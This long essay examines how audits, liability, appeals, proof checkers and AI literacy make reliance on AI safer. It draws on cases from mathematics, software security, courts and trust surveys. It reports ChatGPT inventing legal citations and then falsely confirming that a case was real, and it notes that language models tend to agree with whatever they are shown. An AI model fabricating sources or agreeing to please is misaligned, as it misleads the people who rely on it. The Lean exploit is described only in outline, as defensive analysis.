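Testers find out how a system performs before other people depend on it. Their results go out of date when the company releases a new version, and a test can also measure the wrong thing. A medical system that answers doctors' clear questions correctly may do worse with a frightened patient who leaves out symptoms. Some testers also depend for work on the firms whose products they test. This gives them a reason to be lenient, because a firm unhappy with a strict report can hire someone else next time.

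Liability gives people a reason to check outputs even when nobody is watching, because they must pay or may lose a licence if an output does harm. The threat is weak when the harm is spread thinly across many people, since hardly anyone sues over 20 euros, or when the company that built a model, the firm that adapted it and the office that used it can all blame one another. Liability can also fall on someone who has no way to prevent the harm. If a hospital holds a nurse responsible for every recommendation she approves but gives her forty seconds for each, she can be blamed for errors she had no time to catch.

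No tester can foresee every use, so somebody has to hear about the errors that turn up later. Users don't report errors they don't recognise, and a report helps only if someone has time to read it and the correction reaches the people who relied on the mistake. Scientific journals retract papers they no longer stand behind, but a retraction may not reach someone who reads only a chatbot's answer. Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher in Memphis, and his team asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, the answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but other models have the same problem.

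Being able to contest a decision matters most to people whose cases an otherwise accurate system gets wrong. Even if a test shows that a system decides 98% of cases correctly, someone in the other 2% needs an official to review her case. She can't ask for this if she doesn't know that a machine was involved, and she can't argue well without being told the reason for the decision. Many applicants flagged by Amsterdam's Smart Check were in that position. An appeal also does little good if the official who hears it consults the same system.

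The functions partly make up for one another's weaknesses. Appeals reveal errors that tests missed, and a company that expects to pay for its errors has a reason to fund better tests. But an institution with only one of these functions is fragile.

### What a shared check saves

Suppose 10,000 small firms use the same AI system to work out their sales tax. If each paid an accountant 10 euros to check the result, they would spend 100,000 euros in total. One audit of the system, on cases with known answers, might cost 20,000 euros, or 2 euros per firm. The audit is cheaper if more than 2,000 firms share it. It is probably also a better check, because an auditor can run thousands of cases and look for patterns in the errors, while an accountant paid 10 euros can spend only a few minutes on a firm's result.

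This saving doesn't guarantee that anyone will commission the audit. No firm would spend 20,000 euros to save itself 10, and each would rather read results that others paid for. So someone, such as a trade association, a tax authority or the company that sells the system, has to collect the money. The seller is the easiest to charge, but it would also gain the most from a lenient auditor.

The audit still leaves some checks to individual firms. It may show that the system is unreliable on sales abroad, but not whether a particular firm typed in the right figures. Each firm still has to weigh the cost of checking what the audit leaves uncertain against the likely loss if it doesn't check.

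### When everyone shares the same mistake

Suppose the audit finds nine in ten of the system's faults. The remaining tenth reach all 10,000 firms, which are now less likely to look for them because the system passed. If the firms ran their own checks instead, each check would find fewer faults, but different firms would miss different ones. Even if each firm had only one chance in a thousand of noticing a given fault, the chance that all 10,000 would miss it would be below one in 20,000.

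That calculation assumes that the firms check independently and that a firm that finds a fault tells the others. If every firm asks the same chatbot whether its tax return looks right, they may all be wrongly told that it does, and 10,000 checks are then little more useful than one.

A second audit can reduce the danger. If it also misses a tenth of the faults, but independently of the first, the two together miss one in a hundred. They cost 40,000 euros, still less than half the price of separate checks. But if both auditors use the same test cases, or have the same AI model grade the answers, they may miss exactly the same faults, and the second 20,000 euros is wasted. A regulator should therefore ask how differently the auditors work before cancelling either audit as a duplicate.

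### Mathematics: accepting a proof without trusting its author

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, the language OpenAI also used for its Navier–Stokes proof. No human could read it all. Within a day, the non-profit that develops Lean had run the code through its checker and expressed full confidence in the proof.

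In Lean, an author writes every step of a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and from what it has already accepted. The kernel rejects invalid steps whether they come from a professor or from an AI that guessed a thousand times, so mathematicians have to trust the kernel but not the AI. This is about as good as shared checking gets, because anyone can inspect the kernel and it can check any number of proofs.

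Much AI mathematics is published without such a check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and about 45% of them came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean blog Xena. The company withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. None of the three had Lean code. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that OpenAI found the problem in an internal audit and revised 14 other manuscripts.

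Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, and an author who finds a mistake within a day deserves some credit. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company had also set up a procedure for revising the papers, with advice from an independent group of mathematicians. But nobody knows how many errors remain in the unchecked manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) also quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

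The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, a premium version of the chatbot. A specialist may need far longer to read the proof, so publishing unchecked results leaves most of the work to readers. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in his own field and found seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal check. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) also reports that Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. This would have had little disadvantage for the company beyond a smaller headline number.

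### What a proof checker cannot tell

The kernel checks that the code proves the theorem stated in the code, but not that this theorem matches the one in the paper. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result, according to a passage from Xena's post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees Lean code attached to a paper may easily assume that it covers the main result. Xena recommends a set of tests for anyone who receives AI-written Lean code, and notes that nobody had yet applied them systematically to this release.

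Even when the code matches the paper, people can disagree about what the theorem achieves. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model's new work included a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists. This theory is part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and proving that it exists is part of another Millennium Prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, by a critic of the company, argues that the problem's official description excludes the weak kind of existence that the code establishes. Running the code again cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept every line of it.

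A proof checker also doesn't identify whose ideas a proof uses. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement complaining that OpenAI had rushed out its Navier–Stokes result without leaving time to cite earlier work. In August, a company spokesperson had told Scientific American that OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of its results (*OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). Machines can help most easily with correctness, but giving credit still depends on authors who know the literature and on colleagues who object when their own work is missing.

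Finally, the checker is software and can have faults. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published a few lines of code that made Lean appear to accept a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose real proof in Lean had taken 13 million lines. The code used a function that cuts a piece out of a text. For a piece at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition of the function returns an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Combining the two results "proved" that an empty text is not empty, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

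All stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 had this flaw, so everyone who used them was exposed to it. But Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) stresses that the kernel was not at fault. The false proof relied on the extra assumption that the compiler works correctly, and a standard command that lists a proof's assumptions revealed this. Lean's developers fixed the more dangerous part of the flaw in about three hours and the rest within five days. Errors in the kernel would be more serious, and Xena mentions that Lean has had one. Programmers have therefore written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, since a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in another.

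### Software security: more reports than anyone can repair

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source groups access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find security flaws in software by itself. Anthropic also searches open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, and reports what it finds to the maintainers, the people who look after the code, many of whom are volunteers. It keeps a public ledger of these findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the figures for 2 November, counted by the security firm VulnCheck.

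| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Maintainers had thus fixed about 4% of the genuine flaws they had heard about. The queue was also growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts nearly 12,000 new findings since September and only 15 new fixes. Most of the 37,966 findings Anthropic had announced by November were not in the ledger. In October the company said it had reviewed only about 6,000 of some 29,000 candidates by hand and did not have enough people to check the rest.

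The figure of 217 repairs understates what the programme achieved. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's own data and found part of it unsupported, because the ledger leaves out flaws that partner companies find and repair in their own products. There can be many of these. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Mozilla has paid staff to do this work, while a small open-source project may have only one person, who also has a job and a family.

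That person also has to check which reports are true. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones. At most 15 of the 34 (44%) were therefore correct, whereas Anthropic put the share of true findings at 94.2%. The two figures may cover different kinds of report, since VulnCheck links the curl reports to a new scanning tool that leaves more of the checking to maintainers.

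Before AI, someone had to understand a program fairly well to write a convincing report about a flaw in it, which kept most bad reports away. Now a false report takes almost no effort to produce. A volunteer who has five hours a week and needs two hours to judge each report would take 18 weeks to get through 45 reports, before anyone had repaired anything. One quick search creates work for thousands of people, the opposite of what a shared audit does.

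Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down so that they had time to write fixes. Others asked for every report, and the company sent them nearly 5,000 unverified ones in bulk. Stenberg's project had already stopped paying rewards for reports in January 2026, after people submitted many poor ones written with AI. Stenberg does not reject AI altogether, and had earlier praised findings that researchers made with its help. Anthropic now supports a project that helps maintainers sort incoming reports (Help Net Security, *Anthropic*, 2026).

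The delay matters because a report of a flaw also shows attackers how to exploit it. Researchers usually keep a new flaw private for 90 days or until a fix exists. When the wait for a repair is longer than 90 days, they must either publish an unrepaired flaw or leave users unaware of a danger that an attacker with a similar model may also find. More testing makes software safer only if people can repair the flaws it reveals, and here funding for repairs has not kept up with funding for finding flaws.

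### Courts: invented citations

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. In 2023, two lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca in New York filed a brief citing several decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked the chatbot whether a case was real, and it replied that it was. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm 5,000 dollars and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

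All four functions were present in that case. The other side had a motive to test every citation and a way to report the false ones. The lawyers were liable because they had signed the brief, and they could defend themselves at a hearing. Looking up a citation also takes only a minute or two. Courts should therefore be among the institutions best able to keep such errors out.

Courts do catch material invented by AI, but lawyers and litigants keep filing it. The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of decisions in which a court dealt with such material. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025, and the total has risen since. Charlotin said that about two new cases a week came in before the spring of that year, and two or three a day by the autumn. The database includes only inventions that somebody noticed. It also covers many people who represent themselves, who have no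 law licence to lose and often no money to pay a fine.

A London case shows how AI errors can get past a professional who should catch them. In a claim for about 90 million pounds against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it. In June 2025 the High Court found it remarkable that a lawyer had depended on his client for legal research, rather than the other way around. It warned that lawyers who file false citations risk referral to their regulator or, in serious cases, contempt proceedings. It also held that guidance alone was not enough and that heads of law firms and chambers must take practical measures.

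Some courts have added rules about using AI in filings. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked what it wrote. The federal appeals court for the region proposed a similar certificate for all its cases, but dropped the idea in 2024 after lawyers objected. Their best argument was that a lawyer who signs a brief already vouches for it, whatever tools produced it. A certificate may still help by reminding lawyers of this when they file, though it may not change the behavior of those who sign briefs without reading them.

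Judges can make the same mistake. In October 2025 two American federal judges acknowledged that staff members had used AI to draft rulings with serious errors. Both had withdrawn the rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out the errors. The lawyers could do this because a court has to publish its reasons, whereas nobody can check an agency's reasoning if it sends only a result.

Invented citations are probably easy to catch. When an AI cites a real decision but slightly overstates what the court held, the error takes an hour to find, and an overworked opposing lawyer may not look. As models invent fewer cases, sanctions could fall while these overstatements continue.

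### Experts who want institutions to go first

Many specialists think that individuals can't manage AI by themselves. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports a canvass by Elon University, to which 386 experts responded between December 2025 and February 2026. Of those who answered the question, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives within ten years, and 45% thought that most people would be only a little resilient, or not at all, in adjusting to it. The experts who wrote essays called for what Anderson and Rainie call an "institutions-first" agenda, including independent safety audits before release and a legal duty to let people contest automated decisions.

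Marc Rotenberg, who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues that individuals cannot realistically find bias or error in complex systems, so being able to contest a decision depends on courts, regulators, ombudspersons and professional standards. The law lecturer Fernando Barrio writes in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience* that societies with strong institutions will be able to challenge and shape AI systems, while others will find automation imposed on them and hard to refuse. Antoine Vergne, who organises citizens' assemblies, wants randomly chosen citizens to have binding powers over where AI is used, partly because companies might otherwise capture the bodies that are supposed to check them.

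The canvass's results can't be generalized to all experts. According to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, the university invited more than 4,000 people, fewer than one in ten of whom responded, and encouraged invitees to share the survey. Of the 269 respondents who gave a location, 62% were in North America. People who worry about AI and society had more reason than others to write an essay. The question also asked what would strengthen "human and systems resilience", which invites an answer about institutions. Anderson and Rainie used language models to suggest themes in the essays, though they say they made all the choices themselves.

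The arguments therefore have to hold up without the numbers. Rotenberg's does, because the cost of a shared check and the difficulty of noticing rare errors both support it. But the maintainers' backlog suggests that creating an institution is not enough. Someone also has to pay for the dull work of reading reports and acting on them, and few of the proposals in the canvass estimate what that would cost.

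### Whether trust in AI follows trust in institutions

If institutions make AI safe to rely on, people who trust their institutions might also trust AI. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compares Denmark and Romania, the European Union countries with the highest and lowest use of generative AI.

| | Denmark | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Used generative AI in the past three months (2025) | 48.4% | 17.8% |
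| Tend to trust the national parliament (2026) | 67% | 25% |
| Tend to trust the legal system (2026) | 90% | 45% |
| Trust in AI systems, out of 7 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Consider current laws and safeguards on AI adequate | 36% | 47% |

Danes trust their parliament and courts far more than Romanians do and use AI far more, but they trust AI no more than Romanians do, and possibly a little less. Similarly, Finns' trust in public institutions is well above the average for rich countries, but only 15% of Finns trusted AI services in 2023 and 19% a year later, according to government surveys cited in *Trust‐Affording Action* (Rannisto and Vainionpää, 2025).

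Denmark and Romania are too few countries to establish a general rule. The figures on trust in AI come from online panels of about 1,000 people in each country, and 56% of the Romanian panel had a degree, compared with 45% of the Danish one, which may have raised the Romanian score. In another survey the order was reversed, with 86% of Danes and 55% of Romanians taking a positive view of robots and AI at work. Still, trust in a country's institutions evidently doesn't extend to AI automatically.

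Lucau and colleagues think confidence in how companies and governments handle AI matters more than confidence in institutions generally. The survey behind the trust scores, by the consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne, supports them. In its statistical model of all the countries surveyed, this confidence was the strongest predictor of trust in AI, with a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.11 for knowledge and training. But part of the link may exist because the questions overlap, since people who say they have confidence in the companies developing AI have already largely answered whether they trust AI.

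People's views of the safeguards also probably don't reflect how good the safeguards are. Denmark and Romania are both subject to the EU's AI Act, the main law on the subject, so the law itself can hardly explain the eleven-point gap in the table. Enforcement might differ, but most of the Act's duties did not yet apply when the survey took place, around the end of 2024. Romanians may know less about the gaps in the rules, or Danes may expect more of any rule. In either case, a government that improves its checks on AI should not count on the public to notice, and a rise in trust would be poor evidence that the checks had improved.

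## AI literacy and what it changes

In the survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, knowledge and training only weakly predicted whether people trusted AI. This is not necessarily a bad sign for teaching, because a pupil who learns that a chatbot proofreads badly should trust it less for that job. Several governments have made AI literacy a goal, but there is little evidence on whether teaching it changes which outputs people accept.

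### What the term covers

Many researchers still use the definition in Long and Magerko's *What is AI Literacy?* (2020), which describes AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI critically, communicate and work with it, and use it as a tool at home, online and at work. Hardly anyone had then studied how to teach AI to people without a technical background, so Long and Magerko read 150 documents, including textbooks, university syllabuses and opinion polls. They identified 17 competencies and grouped them under five questions: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it and how they perceive it. They left out programming because they thought most users would never need it and many would find it a barrier.

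The first competency is recognising that a product uses AI, which many people fail to do. The fifth is knowing which kinds of problem AI handles well, and deciding from that when to use it and when to rely on human skills. This is close to appropriate reliance, but it concerns only kinds of problem, and a system that handles a kind of problem well can still get a particular case wrong.

The facts behind the fifth competency also change. In 2020 Long and Magerko wrote that humans remained better at most tasks involving creativity, emotion, social interaction or applying knowledge from one field to another. Some of that list is now out of date, so a pupil who memorised it would have to unlearn part of it.

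On 18 June 2026, the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission presented *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, a framework for primary and secondary schools. The OECD defines AI literacy as the knowledge, skills and attitudes that learners need to understand how AI systems work, evaluate their outputs critically and use them ethically and creatively. The framework has nineteen competences in four domains: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it (Sheridan, *New AI Literacy Framework*, 2026). Engaging with AI, the foundation for the other three, includes recognising AI systems, evaluating what they produce and deciding what part they should play in daily life.

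### Using, judging and deciding

These definitions combine the aims of using AI productively, judging its outputs, and taking part in decisions about where it should be used. People who call for more AI literacy may have only one of these in mind, and a person can be good at one and poor at the others.

For a survey in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 everyday scenarios based on reported incidents. In one, someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks a chatbot for nut-free recipes. A teacher could make exercises from this scenario.

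For the first, pupils use the chatbot to plan a three-course dinner for six, with a shopping list under 40 euros. Those who mention the budget and oven size, and ask for changes when the first menu is too ambitious, will do well. The teacher marks the menu and perhaps the time it took.

For the second, the teacher hands out ten dessert recipes that the chatbot has described as nut-free. Two contain marzipan, which is made from almonds. A pupil who crosses out all ten catches both errors but also rejects eight good recipes, so the teacher has to count both kinds of mistake when marking. To do well, pupils mostly need to know what marzipan is. Pupils who know how a language model works will expect errors, but they can't work out from that which recipes to cross out.

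For the third, the school canteen proposes letting the same chatbot plan lunches for 400 children, and the pupils discuss whether it should. They might ask how often the chatbot misses an allergen, who checks the menu before anyone cooks it, and whom a parent can complain to. A pupil who has never used a chatbot can do well, and even a school that bans chatbots could set the exercise.

The pupil who produced the best dinner menu may well have included marzipan, which contains almonds. Li and colleagues found a comparable gap among 960 adults in the United States. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in an output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that start with the developer, such as careless collection and use of data. Li and colleagues conclude that people can use AI competently without knowing how its makers' choices cause harm. This gap is serious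 for the canteen because nobody can tell from a menu what the company tested before it sold the system.

School lessons on AI mostly teach pupils to use it. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) discusses a review of classroom activities on machine learning, the technique by which systems learn from data. Of the 89 activities on the form of machine learning most common in classrooms, 69 had pupils only operate a model that somebody else had designed, and only 17 had them design or substantially change one. Another review, of 133 activities, found that about 3% taught both how an algorithm works and how it affects society, so most pupils learn about one without the other.

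Some researchers would keep decisions about AI out of the definition of AI literacy. Islam, Morshed and Islam (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development*, treat governing AI as an advanced competency that builds on literacy. They surveyed 300 people in one country and found strong technical awareness but limited readiness for ethical and governance questions. The sample is small, but the result resembles that of Li and colleagues. The comparison with ordinary literacy supports the broader definition. People who learned to read could follow instructions, but they could also read a newspaper and disagree with it, and Long and Magerko point out that the spread of reading and writing had political consequences.

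### What teaching does to reliance

The most encouraging result comes from an experiment in which Chiang and Yin (2022) taught laypeople about machine learning and then observed how they used a model's advice. Haritz and colleagues report that people relied on models that performed well and held back when the outputs were uncertain or flawed. A good course should have this effect, which would raise both of the ratios used to measure appropriate reliance, whereas a course that only made people warier would raise one and lower the other.

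Most of the other research that Haritz and colleagues cite on literacy is about trust, which is a weaker guide. Yao and colleagues (2025) found that people with more digital literacy, meaning general skill with computers and the internet, trusted medical AI more, while people with more AI literacy trusted it less. They attribute the lower trust to "informed skepticism", meaning that people who know more about AI are more aware of its risks. But they surveyed people at a single point in time, so they cannot show that literacy caused the difference. Lower trust is an improvement only where people had trusted the system too much. Learning that AI makes mistakes could harm a patient if it led them to ignore a correct warning about a mole.

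Other surveys on medical AI disagree about how knowledge of AI relates to attitudes toward it. In Chen and Cui's *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, people trusted health professionals less when AI assisted with the diagnosis. Trust fell most among participants who said they knew most about AI, and least among those who used it most often. The experiment randomly assigned the kind of diagnosis but not participants' knowledge or experience, so the differences between these groups may have other causes. By contrast, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* found that 77% of patients who called themselves AI experts were confident that AI would improve health care, compared with 48.5% of all patients. The two studies asked different questions, and a person can expect AI to improve health care yet trust a doctor less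 for relying on it. Both studies also relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge.

Haritz and colleagues suggest that novices tend to reject AI, people with moderate literacy judge it best, and very experienced users may over-rely on it. The study they cite for this pattern, Alruwaili, Alasmari and colleagues' *Modeling public trust in AI cognitive capabilities* (2025), does not establish it. Its participants, 400 adults recruited online because they were easy to reach, reported how familiar they were with AI and how confident they were in its abilities. Confidence rose with familiarity, but no participant received advice from an AI, so the study could not measure over-reliance. The paper's suggestion that "power users" may over-rely on AI is a comment on a chart of how familiar participants said they were with it.

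The suggestion may still be right, since the students in Jones and colleagues' experiment became easier to mislead after the system had given them a run of good answers. If so, the cause is the system's past success rather than the user's knowledge, and teaching might counteract its effect.

In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a single error. In later experiments, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly. Haritz and colleagues infer that pupils who build and modify models themselves will come to see an error as a consequence of the data and the design, and so will neither panic at it nor overlook it. They admit that no one has tested this in a classroom. Dietvorst's experiments support only the claim that pupils won't panic, because greater willingness to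 use an algorithm reduces under-reliance but could make over-reliance worse.

What a lesson says about a particular system probably matters more. Li and colleagues' participants already knew that chatbots invent facts, so a lesson that taught only that would probably do no more than a general warning label. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail are more useful, but they go out of date before the rest of the course. Teachers can't retest a chatbot after every release, so they need current findings from someone else.

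### Learning with AI

The evidence on AI in education is thin. A Stanford University review, described in Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple*, found that only 52 of 1,686 papers, or about 3%, could test cause and effect. It also found that students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

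The review is about learning with AI, not learning about it, but it affects what counts as productive use. A clerk who has AI write a report in five minutes saves time, but a pupil who has it write an essay loses the practice the essay was meant to provide. The result could also matter for judging outputs, because that takes knowledge of the subject. The pupils with the dessert recipes needed to know about marzipan, and pupils who have AI do their work in every subject may never learn enough to check it.

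Three AI literacy researchers write in The New Indian Express that very little is known about which ways of teaching it work. Finland has offered its public a series of courses, *Elements of AI*, since 2018. Few Finns trust AI services, but the courses may have taught people to be careful, so low trust doesn't mean they failed. *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care* (2026), a review of studies on public perception, leaves the effect of national AI courses on trust to further research.

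### Why self-rated literacy misleads

The same three researchers mention a review that found more than a dozen questionnaires for measuring AI literacy. The vast majority ask people to rate themselves on statements such as "I feel confident about using AI". These questionnaires are cheap, and confidence has some value of its own, because people without it may never try a tool that would help them.

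Confidence can be a misleading measure of skill, though, because it can rise while skill falls. If participants in a one-day course rate their confidence at 50 out of 100 in the morning and 70 in the evening, they may have learned something, or using a fluent chatbot may have made them more confident without making them more skilled. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz, people with access to an AI were far more confident than people without it and got fewer answers right. A course that had the same effect would seem successful if it were judged only by participants' confidence ratings.

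Some groups are also more likely than others to overrate their skills. *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) compared how Canadian adults thought they had done on an international skills assessment with how they actually did. The two matched only loosely. Among people with equal scores, men and university graduates were more likely to overrate their performance. The assessment covered reading, numeracy and problem solving rather than AI. If the same holds for AI, a government that offered training to people who felt unsure would miss many who needed it.

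Chen and Cui, quoted in Pearson's *Why do AI-savvy consumers harbor skepticism toward medical AI?*, also suggest that people in their data who claim to know a lot about AI may overestimate their understanding and exaggerate the technology's weaknesses. Frequent users, by contrast, have at least seen what AI does. The surveys of self-described experts disagree, perhaps because "expert" could mean a programmer in one hospital and a keen reader of the news in another.

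Multiple-choice tests of knowledge avoid this problem. The three researchers developed one and found that it worked consistently in the United States, Britain and Germany. But a person can know that chatbots invent facts and still miss an invented fact, so measuring how well people judge outputs requires a test of performance, like the ten desserts. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* argues for testing performance in hospitals, which often give staff one training module and count attendance as completion. It proposes that hospitals measure how well staff make decisions with AI and whether they trust the system as much as it deserves.

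Performance tests can measure knowledge of a subject instead of AI literacy. A pastry cook would do very well on the dessert exercise without knowing anything about AI. To isolate AI literacy, a test would have to cover several subjects or compare people with equal knowledge of the one it uses. It should also cover more than one of the three aims. According to Li and colleagues, Gu and Ericson's *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education in the Wake of Generative AI* (2025) found that tests of whether people can use AI rarely cover its effects on society, and that tests of whether people understand those effects rarely cover using AI.

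KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026) reports that the OECD's PISA study, which compares the skills of 15-year-olds across countries, will assess media and AI literacy for the first time in 2029. The choice of questions will matter a good deal, because countries care about their PISA rankings and schools will probably teach what the test covers. The right answer to any question about what AI can do may also change before pupils sit the test.

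### What governments have promised

On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*, that made it national policy to promote AI literacy and proficiency. The order also mentions preparing an AI-skilled workforce. China goes further and requires at least eight hours of AI education a year, starting as early as elementary school. Estonia works with Anthropic and OpenAI to give tens of thousands of students access to AI tools. Governments can easily count hours and accounts, but these counts don't measure whether pupils can judge an AI's output. Companies that supply the tools also have more reason to teach pupils how to use them than when to avoid them.

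The European Union's AI Act defines AI literacy in terms of informed use and awareness of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harm. The definition covers companies that provide AI systems, organisations that use them and people affected by them. As adopted in 2024, Article 4 required providers and users to do their best to ensure sufficient literacy among their staff and others who operate the systems for them. Placing this duty on organisations partly answers the charge that literacy programmes shift the burden to individuals. But the duty did not extend to the people affected. A welfare office had to train the official who ran a fraud detector but not the applicants, although they are the ones who need to know that they can dispute a result.

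Canada's June 2026 strategy, *AI for All*, promises free AI training for everyone in the country and aims to have 60% of businesses using AI by 2034, up from 12.2% in mid-2025. To study how adults with different skills might receive these plans, Das and colleagues created 3,200 simulated adults. Each was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini given the profile of a real respondent to the international skills survey, covering education, work, health and use of technology. The simulated adults rated 20 of the strategy's policies on six-point scales.

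The simulated adults supported nearly every policy, with 99.5% of their support ratings in the upper half of the scale. Fewer ratings were that high for personal benefit (56.4%) or for whether a policy would improve AI literacy (35.9%). Expected personal benefit depended heavily on experience with technology. Among those who used digital technology a lot, 63.4% of the benefit ratings were in the upper half, compared with 12.3% among those who had never used a digital device.

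Das and colleagues stress that these figures are not estimates of what Canadians think. Language models tend to agree with whatever they are shown, which is a likelier explanation for the 99.5% support than near-universal enthusiasm among Canadians. The gap in expected benefit also comes partly from the set-up. A model told to play someone who has never used a digital device will readily rate AI training as of little use to that person, whether or not real people in that position would agree.

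The simulation is more useful as a source of questions. The simulated adults attributed their doubts to the cost of taking part, rights that are hard to exercise, and communities' lack of control over resources. An interviewer could ask real people who have never used a computer about each of these. The strategy's consultation reached more than 11,000 Canadians, but they chose to take part, so it probably included few such people.

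## Measuring AI, and measuring how a society handles it

Teachers who want to tell pupils where a chatbot fails, and officials deciding whether to buy one, need someone to have measured its performance. The measurements also have to cover what they will rely on it to do. A hospital that needs a system for night shifts learns little from the system's best result on a hard exam.

### Best performance and dependable performance

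Developers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and usually report the share a model gets right. Someone who relies on a model every day also needs to know how many questions it gets right on every attempt.

The gap between a model's average score on a single attempt and the share of questions it answers correctly on every attempt depends on how its errors are spread across the questions. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, correctly answered 62.5% of the questions on all five attempts in a test on real spreadsheets and reports. Its average on a single attempt could have been anywhere from 62.5%, if it failed the other questions every time, to 92.5%, if it failed each of them only once in five attempts.

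If a model's errors vary from one attempt to the next, a user can look for them by asking twice and comparing the answers. If the model makes the same mistake every time, asking again only makes the mistake look more certain. In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) objects to treating consistent outputs as a sign of sound ones, because answers can agree with each other and still be wrong.

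*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, the hardest test that a model passes without error. This requires cleaning up the tests first, because even a perfect model cannot score 100% if the answer key contains mistakes. A perfect score is still limited evidence of reliability, since a system with a 1.5% error rate has about a one-in-twenty chance of answering 200 questions in a row correctly.

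Dependability matters even more when AI acts on people's behalf. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, and never corrects its mistakes, will complete a 20-step job without error only about two-thirds of the time.

### Test scores and useful work

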